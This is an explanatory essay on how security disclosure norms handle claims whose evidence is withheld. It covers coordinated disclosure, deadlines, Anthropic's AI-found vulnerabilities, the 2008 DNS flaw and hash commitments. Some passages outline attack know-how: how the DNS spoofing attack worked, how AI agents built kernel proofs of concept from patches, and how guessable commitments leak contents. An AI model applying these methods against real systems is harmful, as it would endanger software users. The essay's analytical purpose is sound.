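# How disclosure norms treat security claims whose supporting evidence is withheld

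## What a security claim asserts and what its author may hold back

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting flaws in computer systems, usually first to the people who can fix them and later to everyone else. The details that would prove a flaw exists are often the ones an attacker would need, so researchers, companies and governments often announce a flaw or an attack while withholding some or all of the evidence. Disclosure norms are the customs and written standards that govern who gets the evidence, when they get it, and what everyone else must take on trust in the meantime.

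The AI company Anthropic made an unusually large claim of this kind on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the company's new language model had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the paper described only a few and conceded that this made some of its claims difficult to verify.

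### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to break its security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them, adds that the flaw must let someone violate a security policy, stated or implied, by doing what the system was supposed to prevent.

One of the flaws that Anthropic did describe is in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for a great many online services. Its decoder for a common video format fails on a single frame cut into 65,536 slices, where real video uses a handful. The decoder then writes outside its allotted memory and crashes. A video file containing such a frame would be a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do harm, and the distance between the two can be long.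 Carlini and colleagues thought this particular flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. (CERT/CC uses "exploit" more loosely, for any software that uses a vulnerability to some effect, harmless demonstrations included.)

A patch is a change that removes a flaw. The maintainer or vendor (the people or company responsible for the software) writes it, and users then have to install it. Carlini and colleagues use "zero-day" for a flaw that nobody previously knew about and "N-day" for one that is known but not yet widely patched. Because usage varies, CERT/CC avoids "zero-day" and refers instead to newly discovered vulnerabilities that have no patch.

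An embargo is the period in which those who know of a flaw agree not to publish its details. A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number, so that a researcher, a vendor and a customer can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The number only identifies the flaw, and people can still dispute how serious it is.

### Four positions on publication

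CERT/CC keeps a public guide to these choices, which Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) first issued as *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC's current *Disclosure Choices* describes what people do and the reasons they give.

Under a no-disclosure approach, people who know of the flaw tell nobody, sometimes because a non-disclosure agreement forbids it. Vendors may prefer this to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. Some finders also prefer it because they hope attackers will not discover the same flaw. It is hard to establish whether that hope is justified, since the flaws never become public. In a milder variant, the vendor tells only its own customers, which can work for a product with few customers but is impractical for open-source software.

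Limited disclosure means announcing that a flaw exists and giving some facts about it, but withholding the proof of concept or other technical details. It aims to slow attackers until users have installed a fix, while still telling users enough to protect themselves.

Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a flaw, usually with proof-of-concept code and little or no warning to the vendor. Its defenders argue that customers learn the true extent of the problem and can demand action. They also point out that other researchers can reproduce and confirm the flaw, which a more limited announcement may not allow. This last advantage is real, and every alternative needs a substitute for it.

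Coordinated disclosure concerns when and in what order people are told about a flaw more than how much they are told. In the process described in CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the finder reports the flaw privately and proposes a schedule, the two sides negotiate, and they publish together at the agreed time. They typically publish a limited disclosure, but if they cannot agree, the finder may end up publishing everything. CERT/CC favours this approach and cites earlier research for the view that neither telling everyone everything at once nor telling nobody anything is best for society. It also asks whether a person may acknowledge knowing of a flaw without giving any other details, but offers no general answer.

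### From full disclosure to coordination

Much of the early argument took place on public mailing lists where researchers posted their findings, such as Bugtraq and, later, Full Disclosure. By 2001 it had become heated. Elias Levy, writing on the SecurityFocus website that August, called full disclosure a necessary evil. In October, Scott Culp of Microsoft published an essay titled "It's Time to End Information Anarchy".

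The first serious attempt at a written standard came within months, when Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical standards. The draft proposed a sequence of duties for reporters, vendors, customers and go-betweens. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, it grew out of discussions at a Microsoft conference in November 2001, and much of the criticism concerned its definition of responsible disclosure. The draft also made some allowance for researchers, who could publish if a vendor was not responsive enough, as Christey (2002) pointed out on Bugtraq.

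The IETF never adopted the draft, and its two authors withdrew it. That December, Christey explained that many people in the IETF's security advisory group doubted whether an organisation for technical protocols should standardise "human practices".

The word "responsible" did not last either. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that what counts as responsible depends on the speaker's values: vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, and finders call slow patching irresponsible. Microsoft argued publicly for "coordinated" in July 2010, and CERT/CC and many others adopted it. The change was partly in tone. One version of CERT/CC's guidance treats the two terms as synonyms, while in another "responsible" disclosure means that the finder imposes the timetable and "coordinated" disclosure means that the parties negotiate it.

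A formal standard eventually came from a different body, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published ISO/IEC 29147 with the International Electrotechnical Commission in 2014. A second edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), replaced it, and ISO confirmed that edition as current in 2024. One of its stated goals is to give users enough information to evaluate their risk, which limits how much an author may hold back, at least in the end.

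Governments now endorse the same approach. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guidance recommends that suppliers avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. It also cautions against relying on embargoes that are long, because attackers may find the flaw independently, or that involve many parties, because any of them could leak it.

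### What one announcement can claim

These positions all concern how much to publish about a flaw, but do not settle what an announcement asserts. A single announcement can make as many as seven separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The flaw exists | An input or procedure that triggers it on a named version of the software |
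| It is severe | An analysis of what an attacker gains and under what conditions, or a working exploit |
| It is new | A search of earlier reports, patches and CVE records |
| The author had it by a given date | A dated record that the author could not have altered afterwards |
| There are many like it | A count with a clear rule for what counts, and a check of the items or of a fair sample |
| Someone is using it | Logs or other traces from attacked systems |
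| A named actor did it | Evidence that ties those traces to particular people or organisations |

Readers can easily confuse the claim that a flaw is real with the claim that it is serious, and Anthropic's later figures show how often the two differ. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from the company, covers 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical and that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had since examined. The reviewers judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter of the findings were real flaws with an inflated rating.

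Even whether a vulnerability exists can be disputed, because that depends on what the software was supposed to prevent, and maintainers may have their own view of that. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical tally by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, notes that the maintainers of curl, a common data transfer tool, declined to accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

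A proof of concept shows that a flaw is present in a given version of a program, but not whether someone else had already reported it. VulnCheck counted about 1,654 findings marked as duplicates among the 37,966 that Anthropic had recorded by November. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck described a real flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic could also have found the flaw without knowing of AISLE's work, but claiming independent discovery is different from claiming to be first.

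Large numbers need particular care because the total depends on the stage at which someone counts. Anthropic (2026) stated on its disclosure dashboard that it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers across 680 projects by 2 November, and that it knew 629 of those flaws had patches. VulnCheck's figure of 37,966 is much higher because it counts everything on the company's ledger, not just reports to maintainers. "Thousands of vulnerabilities" could refer to candidates that a model has flagged, findings that a person has checked, or flaws that a maintainer has accepted, and the evidence for one of these totals does not carry over to the others.

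Claims about attacks need different evidence from claims about flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 CVE records to Anthropic's work and found that attackers were known to have exploited two of the vulnerabilities. Attackers may have exploited others unnoticed, or may do so later, but a flaw's severity alone is poor evidence that anyone has used it. Attribution, the judgement about who carried out an attack, needs evidence beyond the flaw itself. A file that crashes a server on demand can show that a flaw exists, but it doesn't help identify who crashed another server.

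### Who needs the evidence

CERT/CC reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that every participant keeps asking: what should I do in response to this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The second question implies that evidence can be withheld from some people and not others, so a maintainer may have all the evidence that the public cannot see.

The people who can fix a flaw need the most detail about it, and there is usually little reason to withhold any from them. Christey and Wysopal asked reporters to give the vendor all known details, including any programs that reproduce the problem, because a vendor who cannot reproduce a flaw will struggle to diagnose it.

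Defenders, such as the administrators who install patches and the firms that build scanners and intrusion detectors, are harder to satisfy. Christey and Wysopal proposed a grace period after the fix in which the reporter would withhold the details most useful to attackers. They acknowledged that some customers want those details to judge whether a fix suits their systems, and that makers of detection tools want them to recognise attacks. They also warned vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent exploits, since anyone who has the patch can compare the software before and after and infer the flaw.

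The public, along with the journalists and officials who inform it, usually gets the least information. It has to decide whether to believe the announcement and what to think of the company that made it, even though it has no patch to write and often none to install. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained on the public's behalf that Anthropic was withholding details and in effect asking for trust. That complaint can be fair even if every affected maintainer has received a complete report.

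### Enough to act on

CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* offers a practical minimum for how much an author must say. It holds that disclosure is meant to provoke action, so a disclosure fails if it gives too little detail to make the recipients act. Its main example is the silent fix, where a vendor repairs a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes. Installing patches takes effort, and administrators tend to put it off unless they have a good reason to do it, so far fewer of them install a fix whose purpose they do not know. A missing CVE number has a similar effect, because vulnerability databases and scanners may then overlook the patch.

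CERT/CC allows for withholding a report indefinitely when exploitation could endanger lives or cause severe social and economic harm. The decision stands only while there is no sign that attackers know of the flaw or are using it.

Readers need less information to act on a security claim than to check it. An advisory that names the product, the affected versions and the fix gives an administrator everything needed to respond, but it may include no proof, so the administrator acts on the vendor's word. Christey and Wysopal wrote in their draft that customers should treat information from a vendor, or from a well-established reporter or coordinator, as credible and should not demand a demonstration before applying the fix. This is sensible when a patch exists and the vendor has little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own product. It is less so when the author is unknown, stands to benefit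 from the announcement, or has no specific remedy to offer. An announcement that names no products can support only general advice, such as installing updates faster. The case for that advice depends on how many flaws there are and how bad they are, and no reader can confirm either by reproducing a single bug.

When a researcher privately sends a maintainer a proof of concept, it supports the claim that a flaw exists, but only for that maintainer. Assessing any method of making a claim checkable when its evidence is withheld therefore means identifying which of the seven claims the method supports, and for whom.

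## Private reports and fixed publication deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the maintainer all the evidence immediately and promises to publish it later. Until then, the public has to rely on those two parties, and a deadline limits how long that lasts.

### From report to publication

A private report has to be complete enough for a stranger to repeat the finding. *Security bugs*, in the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), asks for the exact range of affected versions, a description with traces of the failure, the conditions under which it occurs, and a "reproducer", a proof of concept that triggers the flaw and confirms that it has happened. The kernel's developers want the reproducer as source code, a script or something similarly readable, and refuse compiled programs.

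The finder may do extensive checking before reporting a flaw. When Anthropic used its Claude models to look for flaws in the Firefox browser, one researcher confirmed the first bug on a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two colleagues confirmed it again. Anthropic filed it in the issue tracker of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, with a description and a proposed patch. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one, which moved most of the checking to Mozilla.

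The maintainer's first job is to reproduce the flaw. Kernel developers consider an issue that nobody can reproduce to be unexploitable, and therefore not a security bug. This definition makes sense as a rule for handling reports because it puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim, but it is too strong as a claim about software, since some flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally.

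Once the two sides agree that the flaw is real, one of them requests a CVE number from MITRE, which runs the catalogue, or from a body it has authorised to issue numbers. These bodies are often the vendors themselves. The issuer can reserve a number before anyone publishes the entry, and CERT/CC recommends including it in every private draft. Outsiders can infer from a reserved number only that someone requested it.

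The Linux kernel's security team prefers to release a fix as soon as it is ready, but will hold one back for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that the companies that distribute Linux can test it and prepare a coordinated release. The team counts those days from when a fix exists. On linux-distros, the private mailing list where those distributors coordinate, the embargo starts with the first message, even if no one has written a fix. A reporter who contacts both groups at once therefore has two incompatible embargoes to keep.

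Before the patch goes out, the reporter and the vendor usually exchange drafts of an advisory, the public notice that names the affected versions and the remedy. CERT/CC recommends this so that neither side is surprised and each can correct the other's mistakes. The technical details, often with a proof of concept, follow some weeks later, after users have had time to install the fix.

### What the maintainer's confirmation is worth

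For most of this time, the public's best evidence is the maintainer's behaviour. Maintainers have little reason to confirm a false report, because confirming a flaw means admitting a fault in the product and taking on the work of fixing it. They also know the code better than almost anyone and have seen the evidence the public has not. If the software is open source, anyone can read the patch and see what changed.

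A private report to the vendor is a good substitute for public proof that a flaw exists. It also helps support the claim that a flaw is new, since the same vendor tends to receive any rival reports. It is less useful for judging severity, because a vendor may have an interest in rating its own flaws low, and it usually doesn't show who, if anyone, has exploited the flaw.

Readers also need to know exactly what the maintainer did. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as acknowledged when the maintainer has responded to the report in any way. By that measure, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the company's 5,087 reports by 2 November 2026, but a reply does not by itself confirm the flaw. Even a patch may not have resulted from the report. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck noted several entries where the fix seemed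 to be older than the report. The flaw was presumably real in those cases, but the maintainer may have already known about it.

A private report does not help if the maintainer stays silent, which is why a fixed publication deadline matters. A researcher who announces a serious flaw and promises the details by 31 March, rather than at some later time, gives readers a date on which to check the promise. On that date, readers should find an advisory, the details, or a stated reason for the delay. If they find none of these, they are entitled to think less of the researcher.

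For a fixed deadline to work, readers must know the date it runs from. The public can't see most private reports, so it can't tell when a deadline has been missed. Garrity could count Anthropic's overdue findings only because the company had published a list with dates.

### The 90-day clock

Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used a "90+30" policy since 2021. The vendor gets 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Otherwise, the team publishes the details on day 90.

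The security company Trail of Bits follows the same model, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets a vendor that needs slightly longer ask for 14 more days. The company then publishes on day 104, however recently the patch appeared. If a vendor releases a patch on day 89, the details stay private until day 119, but if it releases the patch on day 100, they become public four days later. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to finish on time, but when they don't, their users have less time to install the patch before the details are public.

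Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* recalls a 2015 dispute between Google and Microsoft, which arose when Google held to its 90-day deadline and disclosed a flaw. A vendor in that position can reasonably complain that a few more days would have protected its customers. But if the finder extends the deadline whenever a vendor has a good reason, outsiders can no longer tell a justified delay from an indefinite one.

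In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing that a report exists within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) said each notice would name the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. The main purpose was to alert companies that build other firms' components into their own products. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before a phone maker includes it in an update, and the phone's owner stays exposed until then. Willis expected the notices to be of little use to attackers because they contain no technical details, though some vendors might not welcome the attention.

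These notices name a vendor that can object and set a date that anyone can look up afterwards, but they do not prove that a flaw is real.

On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports for the year. The median time to a fix was 42 days, and only three took longer than 90. Another six reports had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of those concerned Google's own products, Pixel phones or Android, and the two oldest were 141 days overdue. The team deserves credit for listing its employer's failures, which also show that a deadline can force publication without producing a fix.

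Users may still be at risk after a vendor fixes a flaw. The team also tries to record when the first user's device received protection, but it did not know this date for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

### One flaw under two Anthropic policies

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will cut the default deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others, if they are reported on or after 1 January 2027. Once a patch exists, the company generally intends to wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Flaws reported before that date keep the 90-day deadline, and Garrity describes a 45-day wait after a patch and a possible 14-day extension for them.

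Suppose Anthropic finds a high-severity flaw in an open-source library, and the maintainers take 40 days to release a patch. If the company reports the flaw even one day earlier or later, the schedule changes considerably.

| Step | Reported 31 December 2026 | Reported 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Default deadline | 31 March (day 90) | 31 January (day 30) |
| Deadline with a 14-day extension | 14 April (day 104) | 14 February (day 44) |
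| Maintainers release the patch (day 40) | 9 February | 10 February |
| Wait after the patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Full technical details | 26 March (day 85) | 12 March (day 70) |

The maintainers finish 50 days before the old deadline but miss the new default one, and they then avoid early publication only if they have asked for an extension and shown progress. If they never produce a patch, the public learns of the flaw two months sooner than under the old terms. The date for full details moves by only two weeks, so most of the reduction is in the time maintainers have to work on a patch.

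Other circumstances would also change the dates. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension. If the maintainers do not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish at the original deadline. If the maintainers think the flaw is only of medium severity, Anthropic will generally accept their rating, which moves the deadline from 31 January to 15 February. This respects maintainers' knowledge of their own software, but it also lets them gain 15 days by disputing the severity.

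It is hard to tell whether 30 days is realistic. Among Project Zero's 57 closed reports, vendors had a fix within 30 days for 19 and within 45 days for 29, so two-thirds would have missed a 30-day deadline. But vendors often plan around the deadline they have, and open-source projects, where Anthropic does most of this work, can be quicker. FreeType's maintainers fixed four flaws in the font-display library in at most four days each, and Linux kernel fixes took 7 to 31 days. However, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by November, though many of those reports were recent.

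Garrity also criticised the old policy for contradicting itself. In one place, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first. In another, it would wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The new policy has the same structure with shorter periods. The two statements are compatible if the first covers what defenders need to respond and the second covers what an attacker could copy, but the policy defines neither, so an outsider can check that Anthropic published something by day 30 but would struggle to show that it was too little.

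### Silence, denial and exceptions

Under both the Trail of Bits and the Anthropic policies, a vendor cannot delay publication indefinitely by ignoring a report. Trail of Bits publishes after 90 days if the vendor has neither fixed the flaw nor proposed another timetable. A denial is harder for the public to interpret, because people have only two conflicting statements to go on until the details are published. Publication at the deadline settles much of the dispute, since anyone can then run the proof of concept.

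A fixed deadline cannot force disclosure if the finder has lost the right to publish. Nir Chako, a researcher at the security company Pentera, reported a flaw to the maker of some widely used software. The vendor examined the evidence, confirmed the flaw and rated its severity at 7.5 out of 10. It then pointed out that anyone who submitted a report had accepted terms forbidding publication indefinitely. It would not issue a CVE number and gave no timetable for a fix, and its customers learned nothing about the flaw.

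Chako's account names neither the vendor nor the product, presumably because the same terms forbid it, so readers have to take the story on trust. If suppliers followed CISA's advice to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, neither problem would arise.

Exceptions can weaken a deadline without anyone breaking the rules. Trail of Bits may publish sooner or later than planned in exceptional situations, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the fix is unusually complex. Anthropic's looser policy lets the company deviate from its timeline "for various reasons", withhold details for a compelling security reason, and adjust any deadline in extenuating circumstances, explaining itself "as appropriate". Some flexibility is sensible because a rigid rule would sometimes require publishing instructions for an attack that nobody can yet stop. But it also means that a missed date no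 longer shows that the company broke its word. A short public notice giving the new date and the general reason for it would restore most of the deadline's value as a check on the company.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

An embargo can also fail because someone else works out the withheld details. The best-known case involved a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky found in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.net into the numerical addresses that computers use.

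*Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) explained how the flaw worked. When a server looks up a name, it attaches a random 16-bit number to the query and accepts the first reply with the same number. To slip in a false reply, an attacker has to guess among 65,536 possibilities and beat the genuine answer. Attackers who failed used to face a long wait before trying again, because the server stored the correct answer and stopped asking. Kaminsky saw that an attacker could get a new chance each time by asking for endless names that probably didn't exist, such as foo1.example.net and foo2.example.net. The false reply could also name the attacker's own machine as the authority for all of example.net. In Kaminsky's tests, the attack took less than ten seconds.

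On 8 July 2008, Kaminsky and more than 80 vendors announced the flaw and began a joint campaign to patch it. Kaminsky withheld the details until his talk at the Black Hat conference on 6 August, 29 days later, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then. The vendors' joint action was strong evidence that the flaw was real, since so many companies were unlikely to change their products together otherwise.

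The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess that was close but incomplete. The security firm Matasano, which knew the details from conference calls with Kaminsky, posted a fuller explanation the same day and then took it down. By then a news reader program had saved a copy, which natron (2008) passed on in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, reported that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had found the flaw 51 hours after the first announcement. The public did not learn of this until Kaminsky's talk, so the secret had depended partly on de Boer's restraint.

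The patch had probably helped people guess what the flaw was. It made servers send each query from a random port, so an attacker had to guess up to 16 more bits, and any expert could infer from this that the flaw involved forged replies.

Still, those 13 days were useful. About 85% of the servers that people tested on Kaminsky's website on 8 and 9 July were vulnerable, compared with just over half on 25 July. People chose whether to run the test, so the figures may understate how vulnerable the internet was as a whole, and some administrators may have patched their servers only because of the leak. By the end of the month, attackers had tampered with an AT&T server so that visitors to Google got a page of advertisements.

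### How soon attackers act

Kaminsky's embargo gave defenders time because most people could not work out the flaw quickly. Whether an embargo still gives them time depends on how fast attackers act, and published measurements of that speed seem to differ widely.

At one extreme, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), based on the work of Google's security consultancy Mandiant, estimates a mean time to exploit of minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch appeared. The estimate was 63 days for 2018 and minus 1 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. At the other extreme, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days between the publication of a CVE record and the first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*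 reports a median of 5 days, down from 8.5, for a flaw to reach CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

These numbers measure different things. Mandiant counts from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE record. A minority of flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew of them can also make a mean negative, while VulnCheck's median includes old flaws that attackers began using years after publication. All three series still point towards faster exploitation.

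The distribution is more useful than any average. VulnCheck looked at 495 vulnerabilities that it added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and grouped them by when exploitation began:

| First known exploitation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

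For the first group, secrecy did not keep the flaw from attackers, and any embargo only delayed the warning to users. This group's share was higher in 2025, at 29%. In the last two groups, attackers were mostly using flaws that administrators had had plenty of time to patch, so delaying the details by a few weeks would probably have changed little. A 30-day wait matters most for the 15% in between. That group might have been larger if every finder had published everything immediately, but nobody can measure by how much.

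All of these figures exclude flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. VulnCheck added about 1.4 exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 new CVE records in the period. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, it knew of 14 that had been exploited, or 1.3%.

### What a patch reveals

Christey and Wysopal warned in 2002 that an attacker could infer a flaw by comparing software before and after a patch. This once took skill and patience, but AI has made it much cheaper. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave an AI agent the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws known to be exploitable. The agent could read the code, start a virtual machine with the unpatched kernel and test its attempts there, but had no internet access. It produced a working proof of concept for 56 of the flaws on the first run. Each success took an average of 12 minutes and cost about $2.50.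 Repeated runs raised the total to 64.

Pu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which stronger models have since overtaken. But they told the agent which patch to study, while a real attacker has to find it among many harmless changes. A proof of concept that crashes the kernel also needs more work to become an exploit. Even so, they note that kernel fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions of Linux that people run. During that time, withholding the technical write-up does little to stop an attacker who can read the patch.

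Withholding details may be more useful when the patch is not public or is hard to read. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), AI models given only the public description of a flaw produced a valid proof of concept in 8% of cases. The gap between 8% and 56% is only suggestive, because the two studies tested different models on different kinds of software, but it fits the idea that a short advisory gives away much less than the fix itself.

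### The 2026 argument over embargoes

Everything so far assumes that only the finder and the maintainer know about the flaw. In 2026 many maintainers stopped believing this. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) started a long discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Stanley handles vulnerability reports for several large projects and was receiving a flood of them from people using AI. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws in the same way, and to stop keeping them secret.

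Others had seen evidence for this. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaw within a single embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another kernel developer, Willy Tarreau, mentioned up to three reports of the same issue within two days.

One similar case outside the kernel is the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity thought similar collisions might explain some of the entries on Anthropic's list whose patches were older than the reports. More may surface, because by 2 November outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings, and the company had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers.

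Nobody has a good estimate of how often rediscovery happens. Maintainers see only the duplicates that people report, and a criminal who finds the same flaw will not report it. The maintainers' evidence therefore shows that rediscovery can be fast, but not how common it is among attackers. That evidence is strongest for flaws that common tools can find with an obvious request.

Stanley later summarised the arguments for and against reporting flaws openly. The arguments for it were that the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks, that developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services for help, and that an open report would let many more people work on a fix. The arguments against it were that some AI companies promise business customers not to train on their data, and that new information was thought to take about six months to reach a model, twice as long as the projects'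 longest embargo. The last argument against it was that AI services are slow and expensive, so the claim that others will find a flaw with them means only that anyone can find anything given enough time and money.

The first two of these defences deal with leaks through AI services, but not with two people asking the same model the same question. The third does, but it has probably weakened as the tools have become cheaper. Tarreau argued that a determined attacker does not need a powerful model, because they can run a small one several times. Tarreau also argued that embargoes now worked against security, because users stay exposed while maintainers wait.

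A contributor posting as ROI AI called this absurd, arguing that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. This objection is strongest when a fix takes months, and weaker when maintainers can repair a flaw in a few days and would otherwise spend much of that time answering duplicate reports. Stanley settled on a middle position, advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary and to be careful with public AI services during one.

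The kernel's developers went further and told people to treat every bug they found with the help of AI as public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained on 17 May, in a message that Slashdot quoted, that the private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" and that secrecy was making the duplication worse because reporters could not see each other's messages. The kernel's earlier guidance had already allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a common scanning tool. Tarreau had wanted the new rule to include an exception for the rare finding that took real effort, but the published version has none. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle noted that the maintainers of several widely used DNS servers seemed to be reaching similar conclusions.

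Under the kernel's rule, reporters describe the bug in public and mention that they have a reproducer, but send it only if a maintainer asks for it privately. Usually, the public first hears of a flaw when the fix is ready. Under this rule, outsiders learn of the claim at once and can examine the code themselves, though they depend on the maintainers to find out whether the reproducer works.

Tarreau's own, less open response to the end of embargoes was to release fixes quickly and leave unneeded details out of the notes that accompany each change. Yves-Alexis Perez, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who pass them on to users. Perez wrote that distributors cannot study every change in every project and do miss things when nobody alerts them. Tarreau's approach is close to the silent fix that CERT/CC warns against. It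 also leaves the public with no claim to check.

Kroah-Hartman replied that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act would require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, and that distributors could then follow those reports, but he conceded that this was 18 months away. Until then, a distributor that misses a quiet fix leaves its users exposed to anyone who spots the vulnerability by reading the same change.

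## Hash commitments to unpublished findings

A private report gives the maintainer proof, but the public has nothing to check until the deadline. A finder can partly address this by publishing a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the report that readers can later compare with the full text. Anthropic has published thousands of these since April 2026 and has opened some of the records behind them, so outsiders can now see how well the method works.

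### How the scheme works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. SHA-3-224, part of the widely trusted SHA-3 family of hash functions, produces 224 bits, or 56 letters and digits.

A finder writes a report m, computes c = H(m), where H is the hash function, and publishes c while keeping m private. Once a patch is out, the finder publishes m, and anyone can check whether H(m) equals c. If it does, someone had exactly that text when c first appeared.

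The commitment scheme must be hiding, which protects the software's users by preventing attackers who see the commitment c from learning the document m. It must also be binding, so that the finder cannot mislead readers by publishing c and later opening it with a different document.

Hiding the file's contents depends on pre-image resistance, which means nobody who has only the published hash c can feasibly find a file that produces it. Binding the finder to that file depends on collision resistance, which means nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Collision resistance is harder to achieve because a dishonest finder can choose both files before publishing anything.

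A deliberately weak 40-bit hash has about a trillion possible values, so matching a value that is already public takes about a trillion attempts. A dishonest finder can instead write one report about a browser flaw and another about a phone flaw, then make a million versions of each with trivial changes in spacing and wording. That makes a trillion pairs, and there is a good chance that both reports in at least one pair have the same hash. The finder publishes that hash and later reveals whichever report turns out to be more useful. In general, finding a collision in an n-bit hash takes roughly 2^(n/2) attempts, compared with 2^n for a pre-image.

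In the appendix to their April post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they were relying on pre-image resistance, and that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. They were right that it couldn't, but pre-image resistance alone would not prevent someone from preparing two reports with the same hash in advance. SHA-3-224 is also collision-resistant, which does prevent this. A generic collision attack would take about 2^112 attempts, or about 160 million years on a machine computing a billion billion hashes a second.

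### Guessable documents

Pre-image resistance does not protect a document that attackers can guess. Suppose a finder commits to a single line that names a project, a file and a type of bug, and attackers know the format. If there are 5,000 plausible projects, 1,000 files in each and ten types of bug, there are 50 million possible lines. An attacker can hash all of them on a laptop in about a minute, find the one whose hash matches the published commitment, and learn which file to search and for what type of bug.

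To prevent this, the finder can publish c = H(r‖m) instead, where r is a long random value and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The finder keeps r secret until publishing it with m. If r has 256 bits, an attacker would have to try each of the 50 million lines with each of 2^256 random values, which is infeasible. The length of r should be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest finder could later move the boundary and pass off the end of r as the beginning of m.

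A long report full of addresses and code is hard to guess even without the random value r, but some of the records that Anthropic later sealed are very short and may not be. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields in each record, and none is a random value. The closest is the finding's identifier, which stays private until the record is opened. It has eight apparently random characters from a set of 32, which gives about a trillion possibilities. The record also includes its creation time to the second, so even an attacker who knows the day has 86,400 times as many combinations to try.

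An attacker who had guessed everything else would need roughly 10^17 attempts, which is too many for a laptop, though perhaps not for a government with a large cluster. The attacker would also have to guess the exact wording of the title, so the practical danger is probably small. Still, adding a proper random value would take almost no effort and would remove the doubt.

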